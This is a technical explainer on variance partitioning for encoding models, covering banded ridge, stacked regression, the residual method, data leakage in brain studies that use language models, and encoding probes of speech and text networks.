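Ridge is popular for brain data partly because it is fast. The matrix (FᵀF + λI)⁻¹Fᵀ doesn't depend on the activity, so a researcher can compute it once and use it for every voxel, or for every unit in a layer. When there are more features than data points, an equivalent formula, w = Fᵀ(FFᵀ + λI)⁻¹a, is even faster. In the film example, it requires inverting a matrix with 3,600 rows instead of 33,040.

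### Why one penalty does not suit every feature space

The ridge penalty depends on each feature's units. If we express pitch in kilohertz instead of hertz, its weight has to be a thousand times larger to make the same prediction, and the penalty on it becomes a million times larger. The usual remedy, described in *Least angle and $\ell_1$ penalized regression* (2008), is to scale every feature to a variance of 1.

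Scaling the features does not correct for differences in how many columns each property has. Dividing a weight equally among k copies of a feature divides the ridge penalty by k, so ridge shrinks an effect less when more columns carry it. Suppose a unit has a true weight of 0.5 for each of two independent properties, one with a single column and the other with 100 identical columns. With a λ of 1 per recording, the single column gets a weight of 0.25 and the 100 columns get a combined weight of 0.495, so the unit seems to respond almost twice as strongly to the second property.

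A large feature space can also cause the opposite problem when most of its columns are irrelevant to the unit. The model then needs a strong penalty to avoid fitting noise with those columns, and the same penalty suppresses a small space that does predict the activation. According to Dupré la Tour and colleagues, the best penalty for a space depends on its number of features, the correlations among them and how well they predict the activity, so different spaces rarely need the same penalty.

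### Banded ridge regression

Banded ridge regression gives each feature space its own penalty. For m spaces F₁ to Fₘ, it minimizes

‖a − Σⱼ Fⱼwⱼ‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖wⱼ‖²

This is the same as dividing each space by √λⱼ and then running ordinary ridge with a penalty of 1, so choosing the penalties means choosing the relative scale of the spaces.

The penalties also have a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose that each weight comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², and that the noise in the activation is Gaussian with variance σ². The most probable weights, given the data, are those that minimize

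‖a − Fw‖² / 2σ² + ‖w‖² / 2τ²

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ². Nunez-Elizalde, Huth and Gallant (2019), in *Voxelwise encoding models with non-spherical multivariate normal priors*, call this prior "spherical" because it gives all weights the same variance and treats them as independent. Banded ridge replaces it with a separate variance τⱼ² for each feature space, so that λⱼ = σ²/τⱼ². Using a large λⱼ then amounts to assuming that all the weights of space j are close to zero.

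A prior can also make weights correlated, which helps when the features are word identities. *Using multiple high-dimensional feature spaces to model brain activity* (Nunez-Elizalde, 2018), a doctoral thesis that covers the same work, used about 3,000 word columns to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories. With a spherical prior, the activity that follows "month" doesn't help estimate the weights for "week". The thesis instead used a prior under which words with similar meanings tend to have similar weights. With this prior, the number of significantly predicted voxels rose from about 300 to about 15,000, out of roughly 150,000. Researchers can impose the same prior by multiplying the word columns by a table of word embeddings and running ordinary ridge on the result. Linearly transforming the features before ridge therefore imposes an assumption about the weights, even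 if the researcher doesn't intend it.

Nunez-Elizalde tested banded ridge on the motion features and object labels from the film clips. With a single penalty, the joint model significantly predicted about 20,000 of roughly 230,000 voxels. With two penalties, it predicted about 40,000 using the same features and data.

### Choosing the penalties

Researchers choose the penalties by cross-validation. They set aside part of the training data, fit the model to the rest with each combination of penalties, and measure how well it predicts the part they set aside. They repeat this with different parts, choose the combination with the best average score, and refit the model to all the training data. They then compute the final R² on separate held-out data. Neighbouring time points in a brain scan resemble each other, so Dupré la Tour and colleagues set aside whole recording runs instead of scattered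 points.

Trying every combination of penalties is feasible with two feature spaces. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) uses 18 values for each penalty, from 10⁻¹ to 10¹⁶, which makes 324 combinations, and selects the best one for each voxel. The same grid for 22 spaces would have about 4 × 10²⁷ combinations, which is too many to try.

Dupré la Tour and colleagues offer two alternatives. The first is a random search, which draws random sets of relative scales for the feature spaces and tries each with a range of overall penalties. It is fast for large numbers of voxels because they share most of the computation, but the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of spaces. The second method starts from one set of penalties and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the cross-validation error. It works better with many spaces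 but requires separate computation for each voxel. They recommend starting with the random search and using the second method to refine the result for the best-predicted voxels, partly because the distribution used for the random draws biases the choice of penalties.

### How redundant feature spaces drop out

Cross-validation can select a penalty so large that a feature space has practically no influence on the prediction. This is useful when the space is unrelated to the activity, because the model could only use it to fit noise. It also happens when the space is predictive but another space already provides the same information. The redundant space makes overfitting easier without improving predictions for new data, so the cross-validation error falls as the penalty on that space rises.

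Dupré la Tour and colleagues measured this selection in 85,483 voxels from a person watching short films, using 22 feature spaces. They divided each voxel's R² among the spaces with the product measure and rescaled the shares ρⱼ to add up to 1. They then computed the effective rank,

exp(−Σⱼ ρⱼ log ρⱼ)

which is 2 if two spaces contribute equally, and about 1.4 if one contributes 90% and another 10%. In the well-predicted voxels, the effective rank was mostly between 2.4 and 10.3 with a single penalty, and between 1.0 and 3.7 with banded ridge. Banded ridge also predicted new data better. The combination of banded ridge and the product measure remains in use: *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) applies it to three feature spaces.

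Spreading the credit over many feature spaces can also distort conclusions. In another analysis, Dupré la Tour and colleagues predicted brain activity from seven layers of an image-recognition network. For each voxel, they averaged the layer numbers, weighted by each layer's share of the credit. Ordinary ridge used all seven layers for almost every voxel, which pulled the averages towards the middle of the network. Banded ridge reduced this bias.

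### When the choice between two spaces is arbitrary

If two feature spaces are identical, the data cannot determine how banded ridge should divide credit between them. With penalties λ₁ and λ₂, the model divides the weights in the ratio 1/λ₁ to 1/λ₂, and its predictions depend only on the sum 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂. Penalties of 20 on both spaces therefore give the same predictions as a penalty of 10 on either space and an infinite penalty on the other. All these settings get the same cross-validation score, but the first splits the credit equally, while the others assign all of it to one space.

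Nunez-Elizalde's thesis states that banded ridge splits the variance between two spaces when they are almost perfectly correlated. Dupré la Tour and colleagues later corrected this, finding that the outcome can depend on incidental details, such as where the search starts or slight differences between the spaces.

A share near zero is therefore easy to misread. Suppose a researcher describes each word with two nearly equivalent sets of grammatical labels, each from a different linguistic theory. Each set explains 0.30 of a unit's variance alone, and so do both together. Banded ridge might give the first set a share of 0.30 and the second a share of zero. This wouldn't be evidence against the second theory, because the search could just as easily have given the 0.30 to the second set. The researcher could detect the problem by fitting each set alone or by computing their unique variances,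 which are both zero.

The choice is not arbitrary if one set predicts consistently better. Even then, the better set may simply contain fewer labelling errors.

### Stacked regression

Banded ridge fits all the feature spaces in one regression. Lin, Naselaris and colleagues (2024) instead fit a separate model for each space and then combine the predictions (*Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps*). Their procedure for each voxel has four steps.

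1. Fit a ridge regression on each feature space alone, with its own penalty.
2. Use cross-validation within the training data to get each model's predictions for data it was not fitted to, and record the errors.
3. Find the weights α₁ to αₘ that minimize the squared error of the combined prediction. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.
4. Refit each model to all the training data and combine their predictions using these weights.

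The weights depend on how accurate the models are and on how similar their errors are. For two models with mean squared errors R₁₁ and R₂₂, and a mean product of errors R₁₂, the weight of the first is

α₁ = (R₂₂ − R₁₂) / (R₁₁ + R₂₂ − 2R₁₂)

unless this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. If the activation has a variance of 1 and the models have errors of 0.6 and 0.7, their separate R² values are 0.4 and 0.3. With R₁₂ = 0.5, the first model gets a weight of 2/3 and the combined R² is 0.43. With R₁₂ = 0.62, the formula gives 1.33, so the first model gets a weight of 1 and the second gets 0. Stacking can therefore also drop a feature space that predicts well alone. When two spaces are identical, many sets of weights are equally good, but the software that Lin and colleagues use gives each 0.5. They consider this an advantage because it avoids favouring one space without evidence.

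Requiring the stacking weights to add up to 1 can cause errors. Suppose a unit's activation is the sum of two independent properties with equal variance, and each model predicts its own property perfectly. Each model has an R² of 0.5, and a joint regression would reach 1. Stacking has to give each model a weight of 0.5, which halves both contributions and gives an R² of only 0.75. A variance partition based on this score would give a shared variance of 0.25, even though the properties are independent. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint can prevent a perfect prediction, and suggest including a joint regression in the stack as one remedy.

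In their simulations with four partly correlated spaces, the joint ridge regression with a single penalty often predicted better than stacking, but stacking usually estimated the unique variance of the first space more accurately. The joint regression was slightly more accurate for a space with very little influence on the activity.

Lin and colleagues tested stacking on real brain responses to photographs, using seven layers of an image network as feature spaces, with 1,024 columns each. In one participant's 2,000 best-predicted voxels, stacking always outperformed the best single layer, while the joint regression often did worse than that layer. This makes unique variances negative. Banded ridge, a fairer comparison, predicted about as well as stacking, though stacking was slightly better for large feature spaces and banded ridge for small ones.

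### The residual method

Another approach removes the overlap between a feature space of interest, F₁, and a control space, F₂, before fitting the encoding model.

1. Fit a regression that predicts every column of F₁ from F₂. Its weights form a matrix B.
2. Subtract the predictions from F₁. This leaves the residuals, E = F₁ − F₂B.
3. Fit an encoding model that predicts the activity from E, and measure its R² on held-out data, using the same B to compute the residuals there.

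If both regressions use least squares, the R² on the data used for fitting equals the unique variance of F₁, by the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem.

Several studies apply the method with a language model's activations as F₁ and brain activity as the target. *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models* (2022) removes linguistic labels from these activations, and *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (2023) removes low-level features of the text or sound. *Multi-modal brain encoding models for multi-modal stimuli* (2025) argues against removing the control from the brain recordings instead, because the recordings are much noisier, which makes the first regression harder to estimate.

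Both of the studies that remove linguistic or low-level features use ridge for the first regression, and this leaves some of the shared information behind. The ridge solution satisfies

F₂ᵀE = λB

so the residuals are uncorrelated with the control only if λ is zero or the control predicts nothing. In the speech example, a λ of 0.25 per recording changes the prediction of sex from 0.8 × pitch to 0.64 × pitch. The residuals then still have a correlation of 0.26 with pitch and explain 0.035 of the unit's variance, about thirty times the correct value. Cross-validation does not prevent this, because it selects the penalty that best predicts F₁ for new data, and that penalty is usually greater than zero.

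Least squares removes all the linear overlap in the training data, but it overfits when the control has many columns. With as many independent control columns as data points, it can reproduce F₁ exactly, leaving no residuals to fit. *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (2021) mentions a compromise: replacing correlated controls with a smaller number of principal components, the combinations along which they vary most. Any shared information in the discarded components then stays in the residuals. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) uses the method to remove phonemes from the activations of speech models, and points out that it can also remove more than the intended information.

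### Testing the residual method against variance partitioning

*Comparing Variance Partitioning and the Residual Method for Interpreting Brain Recordings* (Schultheiß, Oota and colleagues, 2025) tests variance partitioning, using a banded ridge joint model, and two versions of the residual method, one with least squares in the first step and one with ridge. In simulations with two feature spaces and a known unique variance, variance partitioning slightly overestimated that variance. Both versions of the residual method tended to underestimate it, and the ridge version had the larger error. Shared information left in the residuals would raise the estimate, so it cannot explain these underestimates.

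Schultheiß and colleagues then used brain recordings of people reading stories. A space of 985 features describing the words' meanings predicted activity in regions associated with meaning, but also in the visual cortex. They assumed that the visual cortex result was spurious, since the words on the screen also differ in appearance. A good method should therefore attribute little unique variance in the visual cortex to meaning once the model controls for appearance.

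All three procedures passed this test when the control space had 26 features that counted the letters on the screen. They differed when it had 4,028 motion-energy features, which describe the changing visual pattern of the text. Variance partitioning attributed the least variance to meaning, and the ridge version of the residual method attributed the most. From the ridge result, one would conclude that motion energy cannot account for the apparent response to meaning in the visual cortex. Schultheiß and colleagues argue that the ridge version is weak because it does not fully remove the influence of the control features, which is consistent with it attributing too much variance to meaning here.

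Schultheiß and colleagues recommend checking carefully that the feature spaces predict each other linearly before using the residual method. Variance partitioning does not require this check. However, in the visual cortex test the procedure with the lowest value is judged best, and variance partitioning can give too low a value if the joint model overfits. The simulations are better evidence because the correct answer was known, and there variance partitioning gave slightly too high a value. But they covered only two linearly related spaces, and Schultheiß and colleagues leave larger numbers of spaces and more complex relationships to future work.

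## What the method showed in brain recordings

Three areas of the human visual cortex respond more strongly to pictures of places than to pictures of objects. Neuroscientists have proposed that these areas represent the edges and textures in an image, the distance to the things it shows, or the kinds of objects it contains. Experiments support each proposal. However, the three properties are correlated in ordinary photographs. For example, a distant view often has a thin horizon line and is more likely than a close-up to show sky and buildings.

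### Three explanations for the same responses

In *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015) tested the three proposals against each other using four people's brain responses to 1,386 photographs, 126 of which they kept for testing. Fourier power, which measures how much contrast an image has at each orientation and level of detail, had nine columns. Distance had five, ranging from a foot or two to more than 100 feet, as judged by three raters. Object category had 19, for labels such as "furniture", "sky" and "land mammal". With so few columns, ordinary least squares was enough, and they avoided ridge regression because its penalty makes a variance partition harder to interpret.

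When each feature space was modeled alone, the results supported the corresponding proposal. As earlier studies had reported, the scene areas responded more to distant views, to buildings and landscapes, and, less consistently, to horizontal and vertical edges. All three models also predicted responses to new photographs well. Judged by these scores alone, object category would seem the best explanation, because the category model scored highest in two of the areas and was statistically indistinguishable from the distance model in the third.

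The partition weakened that conclusion. Most of the variance that any one model explained was common to all three. Fourier power and distance explained no unique variance in these areas, and category explained only a little. Lescroart and colleagues concluded that there was no good basis for choosing among the proposals. Their caution seems reasonable despite category's unique part, because the ranking of the models varied among the four participants, and nine columns for edges and five for distance are crude descriptions. Better measurements of either might explain some of the variance that only category now explains.

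The overlap is surprisingly large, given that the average absolute correlation between features from different spaces was only 0.11. But the features that drive the scene areas, such as fine horizontal edges, large distances and buildings, tended to correlate strongly with each other. Correlations among features that do not affect a voxel produce no shared variance there.

The same photographs gave clearer results in better understood areas. The primary visual cortex responds to contrast, but the category model gave fruit and vegetables large weights there, probably because those pictures also differed in Fourier power. The partition resolved this by showing that only Fourier power explained unique variance in that area. Only object category explained unique variance in an area known to respond to faces.

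### From sound to meaning

Speech poses a similar problem, because the sound of a word, the mouth movements that produce it and its meaning occur together. *The Hierarchical Cortical Organization of Human Speech Processing* (de Heer, Huth and colleagues, 2017) used brain scans of seven people listening to more than two hours of autobiographical stories. Its three feature spaces had 80 columns for the energy in different frequency bands, 22 for articulation (such as whether the lips close or the vocal cords vibrate) and 985 for meaning, based on how often each word occurs near 985 common words in a large collection of text. The researchers fitted models using all seven combinations of these spaces to ten stories and tested them on another.

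In the auditory cortex, the three separate models had similar scores, with average correlations of 0.22 to 0.30 between predicted and measured activity after a correction for noise. But the partition showed that the three properties explained activity in different places. The unique variance of the frequency features was greatest 10–30 mm inward from the crest of the superior temporal gyrus, a ridge along the top of the temporal lobe. Articulation explained most around the crest, and meaning explained most further out. The centres of the three unique parts came in this order in both hemispheres of all seven listeners.

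Some parts of the partition were negative, mostly where the large meaning space caused overfitting. De Heer and colleagues therefore adjusted the scores by the smallest amounts that made every part zero or more. This reduces noise, but it would also remove any genuine suppression.

De Heer and colleagues had not expected meaning to explain so much within the auditory cortex. The voxels there differed in which kinds of words they responded to most, at least as much as one would expect in a random patch of cortex of the same size. This counts against a single cause such as alertness. If certain topics made listeners more alert, activity could rise across the region and look like a response to meaning, but all the voxels should then respond most to the same kinds of words. The researchers acknowledge that intonation, which they did not measure, might still contribute.

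The result also depends on how well the competing features describe the sound. *Phonemic segmentation of narrative speech in human cerebral cortex* used pairs and triples of phonemes as well as single ones. These features predicted activity over large areas, many of which earlier work had assigned to word retrieval and meaning.

De Heer and colleagues interpret their map as a hierarchy from sound to meaning, but a map of locations does not show the order of processing, and brain scans are too slow to reveal it. Chang and colleagues (2021) combined electrode recordings from the auditory cortex with electrical stimulation and surgical removal of tissue, and found that processing across these areas does not fit a serial hierarchy.

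### Why neighbouring time points must stay together

In many recent studies, the features are a language model's activations, and the target is the brain activity of people who read or hear the same text. Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models this way in 2021. GPT2-XL performed best, and in one dataset it explained all the variance that was not noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language.

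These results depended on how Schrimpf and colleagues divided the data. In their main dataset, people read short passages of three or four sentences, with one measurement per voxel for each sentence. They assigned individual sentences to the training and test data at random, so a test sentence usually had neighbours from its own passage in the training data. Brain signals recorded close together in time resemble each other (temporal autocorrelation), partly for reasons unrelated to the text, such as slow changes in blood flow.

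Splitting each passage's sentences between the training and test sets inflates the score, as a simple example shows. Suppose half of a voxel's variance comes from a level that changes from passage to passage, and the other half is independent noise for each sentence. The regression has one column per passage and no information about the words. If we train it on three sentences of every four-sentence passage, it predicts the fourth from the average of the other three. The mean squared error is 0.5 + 0.5/3 ≈ 0.67 of the total variance, so R² on the test sentences is about 0.33. If we hold out whole passages instead, the columns for the test passages contain only zeros during training, so the regression can't predict those passages' levels.

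A language model's activations can act like these passage columns because they are similar for sentences from the same passage. Those sentences share a topic, and the model processes each one with the earlier ones as context.

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built a baseline that contains only this similarity. Each column has its largest value at one sentence and smaller values at neighbouring sentences in the same passage. With random splits, the baseline predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL in both experiments of the main dataset, and accounted for 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. In a dataset of people listening to stories, its R² was about 100 times that of GPT2-XL. When whole passages or stories are held out, the baseline has no predictive power by construction.

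Random splits can also reverse a comparison between layers. The early and late layers of GPT2-XL predicted brain activity best with random splits, but the middle layers did best when whole passages were held out. Across layers, the correlation between scores from the two kinds of split was −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to dozens of models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. Once they held out whole passages, sentences or stories, how well a model predicted the next word no longer correlated significantly with how well it predicted brain recordings in any of the three datasets, among models that process words in context. The correlation was significant only when they included static word embeddings, which do poorly at both.

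Leakage can also enter through smaller steps. Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, pointed out that an earlier version of this work standardized the features using the whole dataset, including the test data. The published version uses only the training data. Nastase also suggested stricter tests, such as predicting responses to a new story or to words absent from the training data. Another precaution is to restart the language model's context where the test data begin, so that the test activations do not depend on the training text.

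### How much position, length and single words explain

GPT2-XL still predicts some brain activity when whole passages are held out. Feghhi and colleagues tried to reproduce these predictions with banded ridge regression and the simplest features they could find.

The analysis began with a version of GPT2-XL that had random weights. Such networks had predicted brain activity surprisingly well in earlier studies, which some researchers took as a sign that the architecture itself is brain-like. A sentence's position in its passage and its number of words together accounted for 98% of the variance that this untrained network explained in one experiment and all of it in the other.

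Even without training, the network's activations reflect a sentence's position and length. The network adds a fixed list of numbers for each position to its input, so sentences at the same position have similar activations. One of its nonlinear steps produces outputs with a positive average. Feghhi and colleagues added up the activations of all the words in a sentence, so the contribution from this positive average grew with the sentence's length.

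For the trained network, they added features in order of complexity. The table gives the percentage of GPT2-XL's explained variance that the simpler features could also explain.

| Features in the simpler model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Also static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Also embeddings for each sense of a word | 86.2% | 92.5% |
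| Also a representation of sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Most of the match therefore requires no information about how words combine. The total match was small, since GPT2-XL alone had an R² of only 0.03 to 0.04.

Hadidi and colleagues found similar results with three other language models. In the passage dataset, adding GPT2-XL to position, word count and word embeddings significantly improved predictions in only about 3.4% of voxels. In recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, word position alone accounted for more than 80% of what GPT2-XL explained. In the story dataset, position and word rate accounted for nearly all of what GPT2-XL explained, but it explained so little that this share is unstable.

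Such percentages measure shared variance, and a regression cannot determine which feature is responsible for it. In the electrode recordings, activity at many sites rises from word to word through a sentence. The researchers who collected the data linked this rise to the brain building up the sentence's meaning. A feature that counts words will predict the rise whether the brain is tracking position, building up meaning or both. Hadidi and colleagues recognise this ambiguity, but their result does show that GPT2-XL's score on these data is not, by itself, evidence of shared language processing.

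The same ambiguity makes it harder to find out which aspect of language matters. In the passage dataset, position and word count accounted for more than 80% of the variance that sentence-structure features explained and about 55% of the variance that word embeddings explained. Hadidi and colleagues conclude that this dataset is poorly suited to separating grammar from word meaning.

### What remains in other datasets

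Nastase agreed that random splits had undermined important results, but warned against extending the criticism to the whole field. The three datasets are small, and two use isolated sentences or short passages, not continuous stories. The analyses also covered only brain areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonwords. Nastase cited larger studies in which models that were better at predicting words did predict brain activity better. One of these studies scanned 100 people, and another used five hours of stories per person.

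In the published version, Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three datasets. They also checked 28 studies that used other data and found random splits in only one. With small datasets, the method may even underestimate what a language model contributes. The passage experiments have 384 and 243 sentences, while a layer of GPT2-XL has 1,600 units, so overfitting can lower the network's apparent unique variance even with a penalty.

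Several other studies find effects in brain activity that single words or simple features do not explain. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, participants looked at photographs, and the researchers passed the photographs' captions through a language model. The embedding of a whole caption matched brain activity better than the average of its word embeddings in every region tested. Sentence position cannot explain this difference, because the participants were not reading the captions.

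*Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* compared features of meaning in context with four other feature spaces, one at a time. The context features kept a large unique part in the cerebellum each time, but these pairwise comparisons do not show how much would remain with all four competitors in the model together. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) reports that only models trained on human language have activations that correlate with brain responses in this way. A match based on position alone would not obviously require such training.

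### Dividing the match into interpretable parts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tried to identify which information accounts for the match, as well as how large the match is. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that reconstruct a layer's activations from a much larger set of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are often easier to interpret than single units, but they have to be labelled afterwards. Another language model, GPT-4, sorted them into semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction-related and other features. Two human annotators checked a sample and disagreed with 14% of the labels.

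Guo and colleagues tested the features on recordings from eight people who listened to 27 stories, holding out whole stories for testing. The semantic features alone reached 94% of the best prediction score, far more than random sets of features with the same total variance. The score is a correlation, so the semantic features explained about 88% (0.94²) as much variance as the best prediction did. They overlap with the other categories, so this share is not unique to them. None of the five categories represents word rate or position in the story.

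*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, 2026) included surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is, as a simple competitor to features from the language model's activations. In eight people who heard 200 sentences, surprisal alone explained responses in the frontal language areas relatively well.

In *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, Kolling and Toneva (2026) started from properties with fixed meanings instead. Their feature space, SCRIBE, scores each content word in context on 65 properties, such as "face", "music", "duration" and "fearful". Four language models assign the scores, which earlier work had checked against the judgements of 921 people. Kolling and Toneva compared SCRIBE with one layer of LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta, using brain recordings from seven people who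 listened to stories.

Across the whole brain, LLaMA2-7B explained 0.039 of the variance, SCRIBE explained 0.028 and the joint model explained 0.039. The shared variance was therefore 0.028, or 71% of what LLaMA2-7B explained. The remaining 29% was unique to LLaMA2-7B, while SCRIBE uniquely explained only 0.0007 of the variance. Some of LLaMA2-7B's unique part may come from its longer context, since it had access to at least 256 preceding words and SCRIBE used a window of only ten tokens (words or pieces of words).

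Kolling and Toneva also removed properties one at a time. Removing a single property reduced the shared variance by at most about 3%, because the remaining properties could replace most of what was lost. Removing the top 20 together reduced it by 27%, although their separate drops added up to only 17%.

Some of the 71% may not be due to meaning. SCRIBE adds up the scores of all the words heard during each two-second scan, so its columns also reflect how many content words each scan covers. Kolling and Toneva checked that this does not account for most of the correlations among the properties. But none of the three models in their partition includes word rate or position as a separate feature space, so variance due to either could still count as shared meaning.

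## Predicting a network's activations from labelled features

Noise and limited scanning time restrict what an encoding model can reveal about a brain, but neither matters much for an artificial network. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) points out that experimenters can present a network with thousands or millions of inputs and record every unit's activation. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), these recordings are also complete and free of noise.

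An encoding model with an R² of 0.4 leaves 0.6 of the variance unexplained. For a voxel, some of that is noise that no feature could predict, but for a network's activations, all of it depends on the input in some way that the model has missed. Large samples also make statistical significance much less informative. In the earlier speech example, the speaker's sex had a unique variance of 0.001, which would take about 2,200 recordings to detect. A study of a network can easily use a hundred times as many data points, so nearly every feature will have a significant effect, and the size of the effect matters instead.

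Collecting more data does not remove the correlations between features, because a larger sample of ordinary English has much the same correlations as a smaller one. Complete access to a network does not guarantee understanding it, either. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) concludes that recording technology was never neuroscience's only bottleneck, because even fully observable networks are difficult to explain.

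### The encoding probe

Shen and colleagues call an encoding model of a network's activations an encoding probe. They applied encoding probes to BERT, a text network, and to wav2vec2, a speech network with 12 layers of 768 units. Wav2vec2 was trained on 960 hours of audiobooks without transcripts. It divides sound into short frames and produces activations for each one. Shen and colleagues compared the base version of wav2vec2 with one tuned to transcribe speech and one they tuned themselves to identify speakers.

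They used five feature spaces:

| Feature space | Contents |
|---|---|
| Acoustics | 25 measurements of the sound around a frame, such as pitch and loudness |
| Phonetics | The estimated probability of each phone (speech sound) at that moment |
| Speaker | One column for each speaker |
| Syntax | Part of speech, grammatical relation, the word's depth in the syntax tree, the tree's total depth, the word's position and the number of words |
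| Lexicon | A static embedding of the word, with 100 columns |

The inputs came from 100 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Shen and colleagues sampled up to 15 non-silent frames from each utterance for the speech networks, and up to 10 words or pieces of words for BERT. This gave about 230,000 rows for speech and 180,000 for text. They fitted on 80% of the rows and tested on the rest, and every speaker appeared in both parts.

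They predicted the activations with ridge regression, first from all the feature spaces and then without one or two of them, choosing the penalty by cross-validation each time. They report the unexplained variance, 1 − R², so the increase after removing a feature space is that space's unique variance. When they repeated the analysis with ten other random samples of frames or words, these increases hardly changed (the 95% confidence intervals were less than 0.002 wide).

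All the feature spaces share one penalty. This would be a weakness in a typical brain study, but it matters less here because a linear model with a few hundred columns overfits little when it has well over 100,000 training rows.

### Speaker identity in a speech network

Shen and colleagues first trained linear decoding probes on the base version of wav2vec2. The table gives the probes' balanced accuracy at some of the layers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the individual speakers or phones.

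| Layer | Speaker | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input to the first layer) | 43.7% | 39.9% |
| 3 | 70.4% | 55.6% |
| 6 | 45.7% | 69.8% |
| 9 | 63.6% | 70.3% |
| 12 | 94.5% | 46.3% |

At their best layers, the probes identified speakers with 94.5% accuracy and phones with 70.3%. These percentages are not comparable, because there were about 250 speakers to choose from and far fewer phones. They therefore don't show that speaker identity is more prominent than phone identity.

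The encoding probe gave the opposite ranking. In both the base version and the version tuned for transcription, removing acoustics or phonetics increased the unexplained variance more than removing speaker identity did. Tuning reduced the contribution of speaker identity further. In the upper layers, it also increased the contribution of phonetics and reduced that of acoustics.

The version tuned to identify speakers was very different. In its top four layers, the full set of features explained most of the variance, but the same set without the speaker columns explained almost none. Acoustics and phonetics contributed almost nothing from about layer 7 onward, although a decoding probe could still identify phones from the top layers more accurately than the baseline.

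This last result may not apply to speaker identification in general. Shen and colleagues tuned the network on the same 100 hours of LibriSpeech that they used for the probe, so it had learned to tell these speakers apart. They also tested a publicly available speaker identification network tuned on a different dataset, VoxCeleb, and its results were close to those of the base version. They suggest the difference in data or tuning procedure could be responsible.

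### Why decoding and encoding disagree

A layer with two units is enough to produce the same kind of disagreement. Suppose that two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each have a variance of 1, and that the activations are

a₁ = 10f₁ and a₂ = f₂

The first unit has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. A decoding probe recovers both features perfectly by dividing a₁ by 10 and reading a₂ directly. In an encoding model, f₁ explains 99% (100/101) of the layer's total variance and f₂ explains 1%. The encoding model's score depends on the size of the activations, which the decoder's weights can compensate for.

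A feature can also be easy to decode because it has a small effect on many units. Suppose the average activations for two speakers differ by 0.2 standard deviations in each of 768 units, and the units otherwise vary independently. Speaker identity then explains only about 1% of each unit's variance. But a decoder that combines all the units can separate the speakers by 0.2 × √768 ≈ 5.5 standard deviations, which is enough to identify the right one more than 99% of the time.

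Something similar probably happens in wav2vec2. A speaker's identity is the same in every frame, so the speaker columns can explain only the differences between speakers' average activations, not how the activations change from one sound to the next.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found a comparable gap in a language model that had to complete a sentence with the right name. A sparse autoencoder explained 99.7% of the variance of the activation at the point where the name was due, but the 15 autoencoder features that responded most selectively to names explained only 30.7%. The activation evidently contained much more information than the task required.

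Neither probe measures how much the network relies on a feature. The next layer could multiply a₂ by 100 and a₁ by 0. A feature's share of the variance may also reflect how simple it was to learn, rather than how useful it is.

### Syntax and words

In their second experiment, Shen and colleagues compared syntax and lexicon in BERT and in the base and transcription versions of wav2vec2. Removing either feature space increased the unexplained variance in all three networks, and removing the lexicon increased it more. Both removals had larger effects in BERT than in the speech networks. Tuning wav2vec2 for transcription made its activations harder to predict overall but increased the contributions of syntax and lexicon. RoBERTa and ModernBERT, two other text networks, gave results similar to BERT's.

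Shen and colleagues conclude that these networks represent syntactic information beyond what lexical features can explain. The variance that only their syntax space explains is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the space includes the word's position and the number of words in the utterance. As with the untrained GPT2-XL, position could affect BERT's activations even if it had learned no grammar.

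The word embeddings cannot account for the contribution of the position and length columns. When Shen and colleagues tried to predict these two columns from the embeddings, R² was only about 0.01, whereas they could predict part of speech with 62.8% accuracy. A better test for grammar would put position and length in a separate feature space. Even then, some of the contribution attributed to syntax could come from aspects of word identity that the 100 embedding columns miss.

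Another way to divide the variance avoids overlap by nesting one label inside the other. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) grouped the activations in a late layer of several language models by the token that came next in the text, and grouped these tokens into broader categories. The total variance then has exactly three parts:

total = within tokens + between tokens of the same category + between categories

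On the validation data, variation within tokens made up 69% of the variance in GPT-2 XL and 79–91% in the other models. In those other models, differences between tokens of the same category made up 4–13%, and differences between categories made up 4.3–12%. The three parts add up to the total variance because each token belongs to one category. For the same reason, the method assigns all the variance shared by token and category to the category, even though the category's unique variance would be zero.

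### How much depends on the choice of columns

The lexicon might contribute more than acoustics only because it has more columns (100 versus 25). Shen and colleagues tested this by replacing the 100 embedding columns with their principal components. In the base version of wav2vec2, the first 25 components kept about 57% of the lexicon's contribution, and the first 10 kept about 29%. Shen and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the contribution reflects the number of columns. However, dropping components also discards information about the words, so the test cannot separate the two effects.

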